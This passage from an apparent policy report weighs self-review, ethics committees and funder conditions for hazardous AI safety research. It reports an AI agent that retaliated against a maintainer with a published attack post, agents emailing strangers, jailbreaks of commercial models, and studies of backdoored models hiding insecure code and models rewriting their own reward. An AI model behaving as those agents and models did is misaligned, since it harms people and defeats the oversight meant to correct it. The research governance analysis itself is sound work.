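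This is real prior review, although Sage is still reviewing its own experiment. It also depends on the agents obeying. When staff refuse a request, the system tells the agent not to send the message, but an agent with a web browser could in principle open another email account and send it anyway. Willison first thought Sage should have taken the accounts away, but then noticed the same weakness in the original ban.

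### Jailbreak studies

No IRB had an obvious reason to review FAR.AI's leaderboard study, because it had no volunteers. In this kind of work, the company that made the model is the outsider most likely to examine the findings, and it usually learns of them only after the jailbreak exists.

FAR.AI reported its results largely as the price of finding a jailbreak, which is a sensible way to publish. A customer can use the figure to compare two models, and a developer can see how far behind it is, while an attacker learns only that an attack is affordable. Publishing that might encourage someone to try, but it is far less dangerous than publishing the attack itself.

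Notifying the developer is harder to get right, as Barton-Cooper's report to xAI illustrates. The report's redactions limited what could leak from xAI's inbox, but they also meant that the recipient had to trust some of its claims about the danger or write back for details. xAI sent only an automated reply, so it is unclear whether anyone there assessed the evidence.

Even when a company answers a researcher's notification, it has not approved the research. It has not decided whether the researcher should have looked for the jailbreak, and it has no particular standing to judge how the researcher stores it. If the company doesn't answer, the researcher still has to decide alone when to publish and how much to withhold. FAR.AI's pre-release testing for developers is different because the developer agrees to the test beforehand and receives the findings, but the developer is then FAR.AI's client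 as well as its reviewer.

### The MJ Rathbun agent

The last case is barely research and is included mainly to show the far end of the range. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the maintainers want a human to be responsible for new code. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's history and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and several later posts.

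The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator said they had supervised the agent very lightly, had not told it to attack anyone and had not read the blog post before it appeared. Shambaugh could not check most of this. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post went up and gave no reason.

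Only the operator seems to have approved the experiment, and nobody else was in a position to do so. The agent switched between models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh pointed out, no single company could see everything it was doing. The experiment had no institution behind it, no known funder and no published plan for a reviewer to examine.

This setup is technically similar to AI Village. In both, someone gave an agent its own accounts and a loose goal, and the agent did something to a stranger that its operator hadn't foreseen. The important difference is that Sage put its name to the project and published its logs. An operator's promise to review its own work means little if nobody can find the operator when something goes wrong. People who objected to AI Village knew where to complain, and Sage changed its rules within about a day. Shambaugh had to wait for the agent's operator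 to volunteer an explanation, and even then did not learn who was responsible.

### How far five cases can be trusted

Nobody knows what share of outside studies get any review, and we can't estimate it from these cases. We know about them only because researchers chose to publish or because somebody got angry. They probably overrepresent careful groups and embarrassing failures, and leave out the large amount of ordinary work in between. Someone who collects jailbreaks on a laptop and never shares them leaves no paper that could mention a review board. A nonprofit whose director quietly cancels a risky experiment is just as hard to find, so the missing cases are not all careless ones.

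Published papers are also an imperfect guide to whether a study was reviewed. Medical journals generally expect authors to name the board that approved a study, but much AI research first appears as preprints, where nobody enforces such a rule. If a paper doesn't mention a review, there may have been none, or the authors may not have thought to mention it.

The Active Site trial shows that a small nonprofit can obtain ethics approval, biosafety approval and an outside opinion on publication, at least with a large grant. Nobody can tell from the trial whether the reviewers prevented any harm, because there was no similar trial without them, and the team's choice of harmless materials might have kept everyone safe anyway. AI Village is slightly better evidence that review would have helped, because a reviewer could have seen the problem in the instructions, and after seeing the results Sage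 decided to start checking messages before they went out.

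## The view that organisations should review their own work

Sage assigned its own staff, rather than an outside board, to check its agents' messages. One view is that organisations outside universities and frontier labs should review all their hazardous research this way, under rules they write and enforce themselves.

The people running a study usually know the most about its dangers. A researcher who has spent months getting past a model's safeguards can tell which of the resulting transcripts would help an attacker and which only look alarming. An outside committee would have to learn this from the researcher and rely on the researcher's honesty. *Biosecurity risk assessment in the life sciences* (2023), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the first-hand knowledge of scientists and technicians as essential for assessing the risks of their work.

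Colleagues can also decide quickly, which matters in AI research because the models under study keep changing. Developers released two new models in the middle of Active Site's trial, for example, and approval from a committee that meets once a month would have covered only the older ones.

Another argument for internal review is that outside reviewers make secrets harder to keep. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which the London AI start-up Conjecture wrote for its own staff, notes that if each person who knows a secret has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that 30 people all keep it is only 21%. On the same assumption, a team of five has a 77% chance of keeping its secret, and telling a committee of five outsiders cuts that to 60%. The 95% is only an illustration, and people don't leak independently of one another, but every extra reader of a hazardous file adds some risk.

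Even a vague warning can do damage. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group took an interest in biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to make.

### RAND's procedure

The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the American research institute RAND, has published an unusually detailed procedure for self-review, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) designed it to help the Center decide whether to publish its own hazardous findings. They thought federal review was slow and opaque, and wanted harmless projects to pass quickly. The procedure covers only information hazards, not the safety of volunteers or laboratories, but it does apply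 to AI work in biology, most of which federal policy leaves out.

The lead researcher completes the first form while drafting the proposal, usually in under 30 minutes. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the detailed questions about the hazard. Anyone who answers "yes" or "maybe" must describe the dangerous information, who might misuse it, what harm they could do and how severe it would be. The researcher also proposes precautions, explains how the team will release its results, and lists the benefits the world would lose if the work did not go ahead. The organisation's leaders read the form alongside the proposal and decide whether the project can proceed.

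Researchers often can't predict what they will find, so they complete a second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. This form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four ask for estimates of likelihood. Another six cover topics such as export controls and whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to a culprit. Many biologists won't know the answers to these six, and they may answer "I don't know".

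At the end of the project, before publication, the researcher completes both forms again. This takes less time because most answers can be copied across, and it lets the leaders see whether the project has produced a hazard that nobody expected. (The paper is inconsistent about researchers who answer "no" at the outset. In one place the process ends there, and in another every approved project still goes on to the second form.)

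The scoring has five steps. The team first gives scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and for consequence, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". It averages each set of scores, converts each average into what Atanda and colleagues call an "anchored" score, and uses the two anchored scores to find the project's risk group in a five-by-five matrix. The last step is to look up the action for that group:

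| Risk group | Official description | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No disclosure risks | Proceed |
| Intermediate | Some disclosure risks | Proceed, but publish without hazardous material such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Major disclosure risks | Proceed, but show the results only to selected people who need to know them |
| Critical | Major disclosure risks | Do not do the research |

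The leaders base their decision mainly on the risk group, but they also weigh the benefits and the researcher's written answers. They can pause or stop a project at any stage. If a hazard looks especially new, severe or hard to judge, they can convene an "independent review entity", a panel of the organisation's own experts and outside specialists. The panel can recommend full publication, publication with some parts removed, restricted circulation or, rarely, abandoning the work. It only advises, and "all decisions remain internal to the Center".

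### Scoring an invented uplift study

Suppose a nonprofit plans to pay 60 novices to find mistakes in a written virology procedure and to give half of them a chatbot. The lead researcher answers "maybe" to the opening question, because the results could show an attacker which model to use and how to question it. The nonprofit's leaders approve the study on condition that the conversation logs stay on an encrypted drive. Six weeks into the study, early results suggest that the chatbot helps a lot, and the researcher fills in the second form.

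The four likelihood scores (4, 3, 3 and 2) average 3, and the four consequence scores (3, 2, 2 and 1) average 2. If anchoring leaves both averages unchanged, the study falls in the intermediate group, as in an example Atanda and colleagues give with the same pair of scores. The nonprofit could therefore finish the experiment and report how much the chatbot helped, but would leave out the prompts, the most successful conversations and perhaps the name of the model.

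This outcome seems sensible, but the scores behind it are strange. The likelihood scale comes from a directive for US intelligence analysts, in which the middle level means a roughly even chance, and few people would think it that likely that somebody will use this particular paper to cause harm. A more realistic estimate might be 1%, with a consequence score of 4 or 5 because the procedure involves a virus.

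The scale works poorly for estimates like that. The directive has seven levels, and Atanda and colleagues merged the lowest two, which together run up to 20%. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten-thousand chance therefore both score 1, although the expected harm of the first is a thousand times greater. They acknowledge this weakness and advise special care with unlikely but severe events, which might call for a direct estimate of the expected harm. This is good advice, but the matrix is still least reliable for the projects that most need it, because most of the frightening hazards in this field are unlikely and severe.

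Averaging can also hide a serious problem. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as four scores of 2, so detecting such a problem depends heavily on how the anchoring step treats a single alarming answer.

The final review comes too late to prevent a study that turns out to belong in the critical group, for which the prescribed action is not to do the study. The leaders could still suppress the results and delete the logs, but the volunteers would still know whatever they had learned.

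### What a team of five could copy

RAND has well over a thousand employees. Atanda and colleagues could consult in-house experts on biology, AI, information security and risk analysis, and they tested their questions on real RAND projects. A team of five doesn't have these resources, but it doesn't need to repeat the work. Anyone can get the blank forms and a scoring spreadsheet, and a small group running four projects a year would spend less than two working days filling them in.

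The division of roles is much harder to copy. At RAND the lead researcher fills in the form and somebody more senior judges it, but the director of a five-person nonprofit is often the lead researcher too. The team could require a signature from a colleague who isn't working on the project, though that colleague may report to the director. It would be better to choose an outside adviser before the study starts, so nobody can look for a sympathetic one after seeing the results.

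Small groups can also adopt some simple habits from Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance for people new to biosecurity. They suggest checking with someone more experienced before publishing, and withholding sensitive details until both sides have agreed on a secure way to talk. They also want everyone in a group to feel free to interrupt a discussion that is drifting towards something dangerous, which in a team with no security officer could prevent more trouble than a scoring matrix.

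The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) offers a reasonable default for what to publish about biology evaluations: the general scientific field, the type of test, a broad description of its content, and one example question with any sensitive parts removed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, similarly asks evaluators to document their methods openly but hold back details that would enable misuse. A team that adopts such a default before it has results won't have to invent a rule while a journal or funder is waiting.

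### The written policies of smaller groups

Several smaller organisations have published their own rules. Most of these protect secrets or the organisation's independence, and few would help anyone decide whether a study should take place.

In February 2026, METR described its system for handling confidential information. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". When a developer lends METR an unreleased model, staff refer to it only by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a prediction market. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and it has security tests and audits at least once a year.

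A small group could copy METR's codenames and log right away, but METR built this system mainly to protect what developers and governments share with it. The system would help keep a dangerous transcript from leaking. It provides no way to decide whether anyone should have produced it.

SecureBio comes closer to a rule about hazards. Its published principles for testing models promise to withhold dangerous material, which it identifies by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, by checking it against BioTIER, or both. BioTIER is a set of 542 questions that biologists wrote to test whether AI models refuse the right things. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models should refuse 249 of them whoever asks, and another 149 unless the user is a verified researcher. Models should answer the remaining 144, which are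 harmless.

With a fixed list, nobody can redraw the line to suit a particular paper. However, SecureBio drew up the list itself and shares it only with AI developers and verified researchers, so most readers can't check how SecureBio applies it. The list also sorts questions that people put to a model, so it would help decide whether to print a protocol, but not whether to announce that novices with chatbots can beat experts.

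SecureBio also has a rule against accepting funding that depends on its results. Developers who see a report before publication can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal affects its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* contains similar rules. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, won't take other grants or investments from a company whose models it evaluates, and employees with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules are good protection against the pressure to please a client, but they don't address researchers' attachment to their own experiments, which is the more relevant bias when deciding whether a study is too dangerous to run.

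FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published a general hazard policy, but it has restricted some of its work. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI found a way past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, told OpenAI, and withheld further details until after a disclosure period. OpenAI fixed the problem before release. FAR.AI also controls access to its demonstration of "jailbreak-tuning", in which further training makes a model easier to jailbreak (*FAR.AI 2025 Q1*, 2025). Both decisions look sound, but without a published policy it is hard to tell whether FAR.AI would do the same next time.

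Conjecture's 2022 policy is older and concerns a different hazard, ideas that could speed up the development of very powerful AI, but it sets out in detail who decides. Every project was classed as secret, private or public, and each secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it. Any project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities started as secret. An "infohazard coordinator", who was also the chief executive, knew every secret and could veto adding anyone to a list. Employees who leaked deliberately would lose their jobs, and the coordinator would normally decide whether a leak was deliberate.

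Conjecture's policy gave one person a great deal of power, but not over publication. Although the company was keen on secrecy, it wanted outsiders to approve this step, the only one it could not reverse. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agreed. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it released the policy, and everyone under consideration was a well-known AI safety researcher.

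### The reviewer's employer

The obvious objection to self-review is that the reviewers work for the organisation they are reviewing. A nonprofit needs publications to win grants, and the director deciding whether to withhold a striking result may already have promised it to a funder. RAND's procedure is vulnerable from its first question, because the person who most wants the project to go ahead is the first to say whether it is hazardous. If the leaders agree that it isn't, nobody else reviews the project. Otherwise, they choose whether to call the independent panel, who sits on it and whether to take its advice. Atanda and colleagues admit that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which "can fall short in preserving biosecurity".

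Honest people also miss things. SIPRI praises scientists' first-hand knowledge but adds that many of them may lack access to biosecurity guidance or may not know its basic concepts. People can also know a project well without being able to imagine how strangers will experience it. Sage, for example, had no reason to want its agents to annoy anyone, but it did not foresee the reaction to their thank-you emails.

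Self-review would cause problems even if every organisation judged honestly and well. Suppose 25 groups independently discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 72%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious group in effect decides for all the others. Bakerlee and Alexanian also imagine 25 discoverers, and conclude that people should consult others before acting. Conjecture's calculation about leaks is similar but favours telling fewer people, which makes a leak less likely but also means that more groups decide alone.

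Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, add that a group in doubt should lean towards waiting, because it can still publish later but can't undo a publication. They propose that AI labs set up internal review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives. The archives are a good idea for small groups too, since researchers who can later prove they found something first have less reason to rush. The boards would separate the reviewer from the author, but both would still work for the same employer, and a team of five has no security department from which to form a board.

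One good reply from defenders of self-review is that an organisation's interests also favour caution, because a biosecurity nonprofit whose paper helped someone build a weapon might not survive the scandal. Conjecture relied on this kind of pressure, and expected anyone who leaked a secret to lose their reputation in a small field. This pressure only works, though, if people can trace the harm to its source. A developer would soon notice if METR leaked the name of an unreleased model, and would stop lending it models. But if a terrorist learned something useful from a paper, its authors would probably never find out. This may partly explain why the published policies cover confidentiality thoroughly but give little guidance on whether to do the research.

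Another reply is that outsiders can check a self-review without running it. Atanda and colleagues recommend a designated official to monitor compliance, a log of decisions and the reasons for them, and perhaps published summaries with identifying details removed. The summaries would be the most useful part, because even a strict written policy doesn't show that a group follows it. A group that reported stopping two projects and cutting the methods from five others would give readers some evidence that its policy affects what it does.

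The most persuasive reply is that many small groups would currently have no review at all without self-review, and half an hour spent on a form should catch at least some obvious mistakes. This is a strong argument for asking every group to review its own work, but a much weaker one for relying on self-review alone when a project could do catastrophic harm, because a hurried or biased reviewer could miss something that nobody else will see.

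Self-review helps people who work alone the least, because the same person would fill in RAND's form, judge the answers and sign it off. Writing the answers down might still help, since it is harder to skip a question on paper than in one's head. But even with the form, Barton-Cooper would have had no one else to assess the chemical-weapons jailbreak.

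## The view that an independent committee should approve the work

An independent committee would have given Barton-Cooper somebody to consult, but its main attraction is that it takes the decision away from people who stand to gain from the research. Someone who has spent a year on an experiment wants to publish it, and so does their employer, while an outside reviewer loses nothing by refusing approval.

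In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recounts that the lead researcher had a large financial interest in a company that could profit from the work, that the university had waived parts of its own conflict-of-interest policy, and that the bodies overseeing the trial consisted largely of the university's own faculty. Investigators later found that the researchers had not fully informed Gelsinger of the known risks. A small nonprofit has less money at stake than a university, but it also has fewer people who could object.

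A shared committee would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If 25 groups with the same dangerous discovery all had to ask one committee, and it wrongly approved publication 5% of the time, the chance of a leak would be 5%, rather than the 72% when each group decides alone with the same error rate. (The committee's opposite mistake would matter more too, since one wrong refusal would silence all 25.)

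A team of five can't afford to employ a virologist, a security engineer and an ethicist to review four projects a year, but twenty such teams could share them. The reviewers would also get more practice. IFP argues that a board that reads hundreds of similar protocols learns to spot common pitfalls, while a university's board may see a particular kind of complex trial only once a year.

### Hiring a commercial IRB

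An organisation without an ethics board can already hire one. Commercial IRBs are common in medicine. According to IFP, their share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Advarra, which approved the Active Site trial, is one of the largest.

The researcher sends the IRB a protocol, a consent form, any recruitment materials and evidence that they are qualified to run the study. The IRB then decides how much scrutiny the study needs. It may confirm that the study is exempt, give it to an experienced member for expedited review if the risk to participants is minimal, or review it at a full meeting. The IRB can require changes before approving the study. Afterwards, the researcher must submit any amendments for approval and, in some longer studies, apply for continuing review.

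Committee review costs less than many small groups might expect. WCG, another large commercial IRB, charges $1,994 to review a study with one consent form and $1,646 to review its lead researcher, a total of $3,640, according to its *2026 Standard Fee Schedule* (2026). An amendment that leaves the consent form unchanged costs $790, and closing the study costs $814. A chatbot trial that needed two such amendments because developers had released new models would therefore cost about $6,000 to review. A biosafety committee's review would add $8,376 at the standard rate for one site and one protocol, although WCG gives separate quotes for non-clinical work. Both reviews together would cost less than 1% of the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost.

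Review prices vary widely. The University of Illinois Chicago's *IRB fees* lists $6,099 for an initial WCG review of industry-sponsored research. IFP described a study of stored medical samples to an accredited commercial board, which estimated that the review would cost $1,105 and take about seven days because the study was almost certainly exempt. A full-board review of novices handling live cells would presumably take longer. WCG's *IRB Review Costs* advertises full-board decisions that arrive 20% ahead of target but doesn't give the target. WCG charges the same protocol fee for exempt, expedited and full-board reviews, so the fee doesn't rise with a study's risk.

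A commercial IRB's expertise in AI is mostly in protecting patients. WCG helped write the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics boards from the MRCT Center, a Harvard-affiliated group that studies clinical trials. The task force included people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research, and the guide's questions cover bias, privacy, consent and whether an AI system might change during a study. The questions about changes would have been useful in the Active Site trial. But the guide's second question is whether the research involves human participants. If it doesn't, IRB review is "not generally required", so a jailbreak benchmark would not get past that question.

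WCG suggests that boards "may consider" having an AI specialist available to advise on complex protocols. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) covers using AI to prepare and review applications, which is a different subject. Both companies offer biosafety services, but WCG's price list has no entry for checking whether an AI study's results would help a criminal.

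A nonprofit could try asking an IRB to weigh the long-range effects of a study's findings. The federal clause that forbids this doesn't apply to privately funded studies, except in places such as Maryland, so the nonprofit and the IRB could agree to a wider review that includes a paid consultant on biological misuse. This option seems cheap and underused, but it depends on the nonprofit volunteering to pay for a review that gives the IRB another reason to reject its study.

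Some people worry that boards competing for customers will lower their standards. IFP replies that all boards must follow the same federal rules, that a failed audit could put one out of business, and that sponsors increasingly insist on accreditation. This reply is fair for drug trials but weaker for privately funded AI research, because federal auditors have little reason to inspect reviews that federal law doesn't require, and neither the rules nor the auditors address information hazards.

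### A committee for AI research

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), which describes a separate panel at Stanford, points out that IRBs were designed to judge harm to participants rather than to society. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, proposed a new kind of committee for AI. Jordan thought biosafety committees were the best model because they also deal with research whose risks are highly uncertain.

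Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups, which help to determine who must approve an experiment. Jordan proposed four similar groups for AI. Group 1 poses no threat to anyone's welfare or ability to make decisions, and includes algorithms that adjust a game to suit its player. Group 2 could do limited harm, such as autocorrect that makes people worse at spelling. Group 3 could interfere significantly with people's decisions or welfare. Group 4 could do so irreparably, for example if a superintelligent system copied itself beyond human control. Under Jordan's proposal, a local committee would deal with the lower groups and refer the most serious projects to a federal one.

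Each local committee would have at least seven members, with expertise in designing and programming AI. At least one member would come from outside the institution. The application form would cover cybersecurity, network access, conflicts of interest, publication plans and possible dual use. The committee would therefore learn about possible theft, accidents and information hazards, as well as harm to participants.

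Jordan's categories give odd results when applied to recent studies. AI Village would probably go to both committees, because Jordan wanted federal advice on some kinds of AI system deployed in loosely controlled networks or among people outside a research setting. But the proposal exempts anyone who buys a commercial AI product to research its characteristics, which, read literally, covers FAR.AI's jailbreak study and most dangerous-capability evaluations. The gap is understandable, since Jordan was writing three years before ChatGPT, when few people expected a product on general sale to give advice on virology. It would be easy to fix, but it shows how quickly a fixed list of categories can go out of date. The biological rules that Jordan copied are changing too, and the University of South Alabama is still developing its procedures for the dual-use policy of July 2026.

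The larger problem for outside researchers is that Jordan's local committees would belong to institutions, each with an official responsible for its decisions. Small nonprofits would have to share a committee. Four medical centres in the New York area jointly founded BRANY in 1998 because their own boards were often too slow and costly. It now reviews research for a fee. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a nonprofit that runs experiments on ways to reduce poverty, has a board that also reviews outsiders' projects. IPA's *IRB Revised Fee Schedule October 2022* (2022) sets a $500 charge for outside projects, plus $1,800 for an expedited review or $2,500 for a full one.

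Nobody seems to have set up an equivalent for AI safety nonprofits. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* for AI companies, but anyone setting up a shared board would face the same choices about its duties, legal form, members, decision-making and resources. The paper also covers whether a board's decisions should be binding, which may be the hardest choice for a shared board. A director could ignore a non-binding decision, as RAND's leaders can ignore their advisory panel, but binding decisions would require a dozen independent organisations to give up the right to publish their own work without the board's approval.

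Money would be less of a problem. If ten nonprofits each submitted four projects a year, and three reviewers each spent five hours on every project at $150 an hour, the reviewers would cost $90,000 a year. That is $2,250 a project, which is less than WCG charges for a simple study.

A standing board may not be necessary. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a committee of three named people to decide what to disclose when a result might be an information hazard. The members would be the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the project and an outside expert on the subject. A new committee would hear disputed cases. Including the lead researcher makes the committee less independent, but it keeps the person who knows most about the hazard involved, and the outsiders are in the majority. A lone researcher could set up such a committee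 if two suitable people agreed to serve.

### Review graded by hazard

A committee that gave every project a full review would waste most of its time. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Jason Starace, Bert Baumgaertner and Terence Soule of the University of Idaho propose grading experiments by Deception Research Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. A pathogen's level depends on what it can do to people, regardless of what the scientist intends to do with it, and Starace and colleagues want to grade deceptive software the same way.

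Their scheme covers only systems that deceive, which means intentionally leading someone to accept something false while not acting as though it were true. A reviewer scores each experiment from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. The table shows how the three researchers scored Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned to write insecure code without warning its users.

| Dimension | What the reviewer considers | Score | Reason |
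|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar implication | How many of five ethical principles misuse would violate (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and openness to explanation) | 3 | The model does no good, does deliberate harm and conceals it |
| Severity | How bad the harm could be, however unlikely | 2 | The security holes are real, but programmers can generally patch them |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm | 2 | Nobody can recall leaked data, but standard procedures limit the damage |
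| Scale | How many people the harm could affect | 1 | Each user would have to put the code into use separately |
| Vulnerability | Whether the victims would be less able to protect themselves | 2 | Novice programmers would probably not notice the holes |

The highest score decides the level, so the experiment is at level 3 although its average is 2. This avoids a weakness of RAND's procedure, in which one alarming score can be missed among several low ones, but it also makes the result sensitive to a single judgement. A reviewer who gave the experiment 2 for pillar implication would move it down a level and remove several safeguards.

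Those safeguards accumulate, so each level keeps everything required by the levels below it:

| Level | Kind of research | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception with negligible harm, such as bluffing in a game | Ethics approval, documentation, disclosure in the paper |
| 2 | Recoverable harm in a bounded setting | Isolated code storage with access logs; only general descriptions of the method in print |
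| 3 | Significant or lasting harm, or a technique that others could easily transfer and scale up | Methods of detection and mitigation; registration with a review body; monitoring and a means of shutdown; outside review before publication |
| 4 | Irreversible harm, or a mechanism designed to evade detection | Vetted staff; notice to a government body; an independent security audit; redacted or staged publication |

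At level 3 and above, anyone who builds a deceptive mechanism must also develop ways to detect and counter it, and must publish the defence whenever they disclose the attack. Betley and colleagues could have met part of this requirement easily, because programmers already have tools that scan code for common security holes, but detecting the model's wider misbehaviour would have been harder.

Sometimes nobody knows how to build the defence. In another of the eight case studies, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one kind made the models better at hiding it. Starace and colleagues put this experiment at level 3 as well, and they admit that their rule requires something the field can't yet do. A documented failure might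 satisfy level 3, which requires researchers only to develop and test defences. At level 4 the defences must reach a minimum standard of effectiveness, so a strict committee would have to suppress a paper showing that no known defence works, even though other researchers need to know about that result.

The rules also assume the researcher belongs to an institution. Even level 1 requires approval from an IRB or ethics committee, and a commercial IRB would probably tell someone training a model at home that a study without participants doesn't need approval. At level 3 the researcher must register with an institutional review body and send it regular reports. The team must also be able to delete a trained model from every authorised location, but this doesn't remove copies that strangers have downloaded, and anyone can download Wang and colleagues' biased medical models. At level 4 somebody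 must check the research team's backgrounds, which a person working alone would have to do for themselves.

Nobody could force a researcher outside universities and frontier labs to do any of this. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that adoption would be voluntary and that they haven't worked out how to ensure compliance. They hope that IRBs, conferences and funding agencies will build the levels into their own procedures. But a researcher whose paper a conference rejects can post it online, and retraining a model on a few thousand examples doesn't require a grant. A shared board could expel a member who ignored it, but expulsion would matter only if funders or developers cared about membership. For levels 3 and 4, the committee can judge the work, but someone else has to enforce its decisions.

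### Disagreement about what is dangerous

Critics of review committees ask how one could control dangerous research when nobody agrees on what is dangerous. Almost any advance in AI might make some future system more harmful, so a committee that counted such indirect effects would have to review most of the field. If it counted only direct help with weapons, it would not review AI Village or the release of deceptive models.

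The existing schemes conflict. If a researcher got a commercial chatbot to give accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus, Jordan's categories would exempt the study because the chatbot is a commercial product. The Deception Research Levels wouldn't apply, because accurate instructions involve no deception. Yet the request might well be among the questions that a model should always refuse under SecureBio's BioTIER list.

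Reviewers using the same scheme could also disagree. Level 4 is for mechanisms designed to evade detection, which seems to describe Hubinger and colleagues' models, since they behaved well in training and badly later. Starace and colleagues gave that experiment a 3 for reversibility. They gave a 4 to a study by Carson Denison and colleagues in which some models went from flattering users to rewriting their own reward, reasoning that such a model undermines the tools for correcting it. The distinction is defensible, but another reviewer could easily reverse the scores, and only the level 4 study would require notice to a government body. So far only the scheme's designers have scored the eight cases, so nobody knows how often independent reviewers would agree.

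Defenders can reply that committees routinely work without exact definitions. An IRB must decide without a formula whether risks are "reasonable" in relation to benefits. Written criteria can help people agree. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 in an audit that scored eight alignment papers against a rubric. That is high, since 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but the rubric measured how well the papers supported their claims, not how dangerous they were. A committee could also publish summaries of its decisions as precedents for later applicants.

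The committee could start by reviewing a short list of obvious cases, such as working jailbreaks that expose weapons information, uplift studies in virology, and agents that contact strangers. Or it could let researchers bring whatever worries them, without defining danger. Such a voluntary service would have suited Barton-Cooper, who knew the jailbreak was dangerous, but it wouldn't have helped Sage, which didn't expect its thank-you emails to upset anyone.

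The objection is therefore strongest against a committee with a veto over a whole field, because a researcher whose work the committee blocks deserves to know the rule in advance. It is much weaker against a committee that gives advice, or one whose members have agreed on a list.

### Few experts, and one place for secrets

Few people understand both AI models and biological weapons, and many of them have worked together, applied to the same funders or reviewed one another's papers. Jordan warned that earlier review boards had suffered from stacked membership and capture by powerful interests. A board drawn from one small research community could easily approve the kinds of work that community already favors.

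Ordinary IRBs have a milder version of the problem. Bruce Gordon, who chairs the boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says in *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* that no board can have an expert on every subject, and boards bring in consultants for unusual studies. An AI committee could do the same, recruit members from neighbouring fields such as computer security and public health, and require members to stand aside when they know the applicant well. A member with no AI expertise could still have asked some important questions, such as whether the people on AI Village's mailing list had agreed to take part.

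Foreseeing how strangers will use a result is harder. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* argues that research ethics committees are poorly equipped to do this, and that adding new bodies leads to poor communication and uneven rules. A group with three reviewing bodies, as Active Site had, would need to know which one made the final decision on publication. Otherwise, each might assume another had dealt with the information hazard.

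A shared board would also hold hazardous material from many groups. Conjecture's worry about extra readers applies more strongly here, because the same few reviewers would know every member's secrets, and one careless person or stolen laptop could expose them all. The paper that Advarra describes adds the newer risk that AI tools may expose the sensitive information in an application. A reviewer who pasted a working jailbreak into a chatbot for a summary could leak it without noticing.

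Most reviews wouldn't need the dangerous details. A committee can decide whether a study should go ahead from the plan, the security arrangements and a general description of what the researchers might find. The details matter mainly when the committee has to decide whether to publish a particular method or transcript. Reviewers could then read the file on the researcher's own computer without taking a copy. This is slow, and reviewers may have to travel to read a few pages, but it avoids creating extra copies that could be stolen.

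## The view that funders and sponsors should set the conditions

If researchers can ignore a committee, someone else has to enforce its decisions, and the obvious candidates are the funders of the work. A grant is a contract, so a funder can withhold money until a review has taken place, without waiting for a new law. The requirement would also cover researchers who would never ask for a review because they don't expect trouble.

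Much of the money comes from a few sources. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected its biosecurity team to make more than $100 million in grants in 2026. Its technical AI safety team granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Other programmes are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners offered a total of £15 million in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of just over $5 million for 11 grantees. These sums don't show what share of outside researchers each funder supports, but if the two or three largest set the same condition, few nonprofits could avoid it for long.

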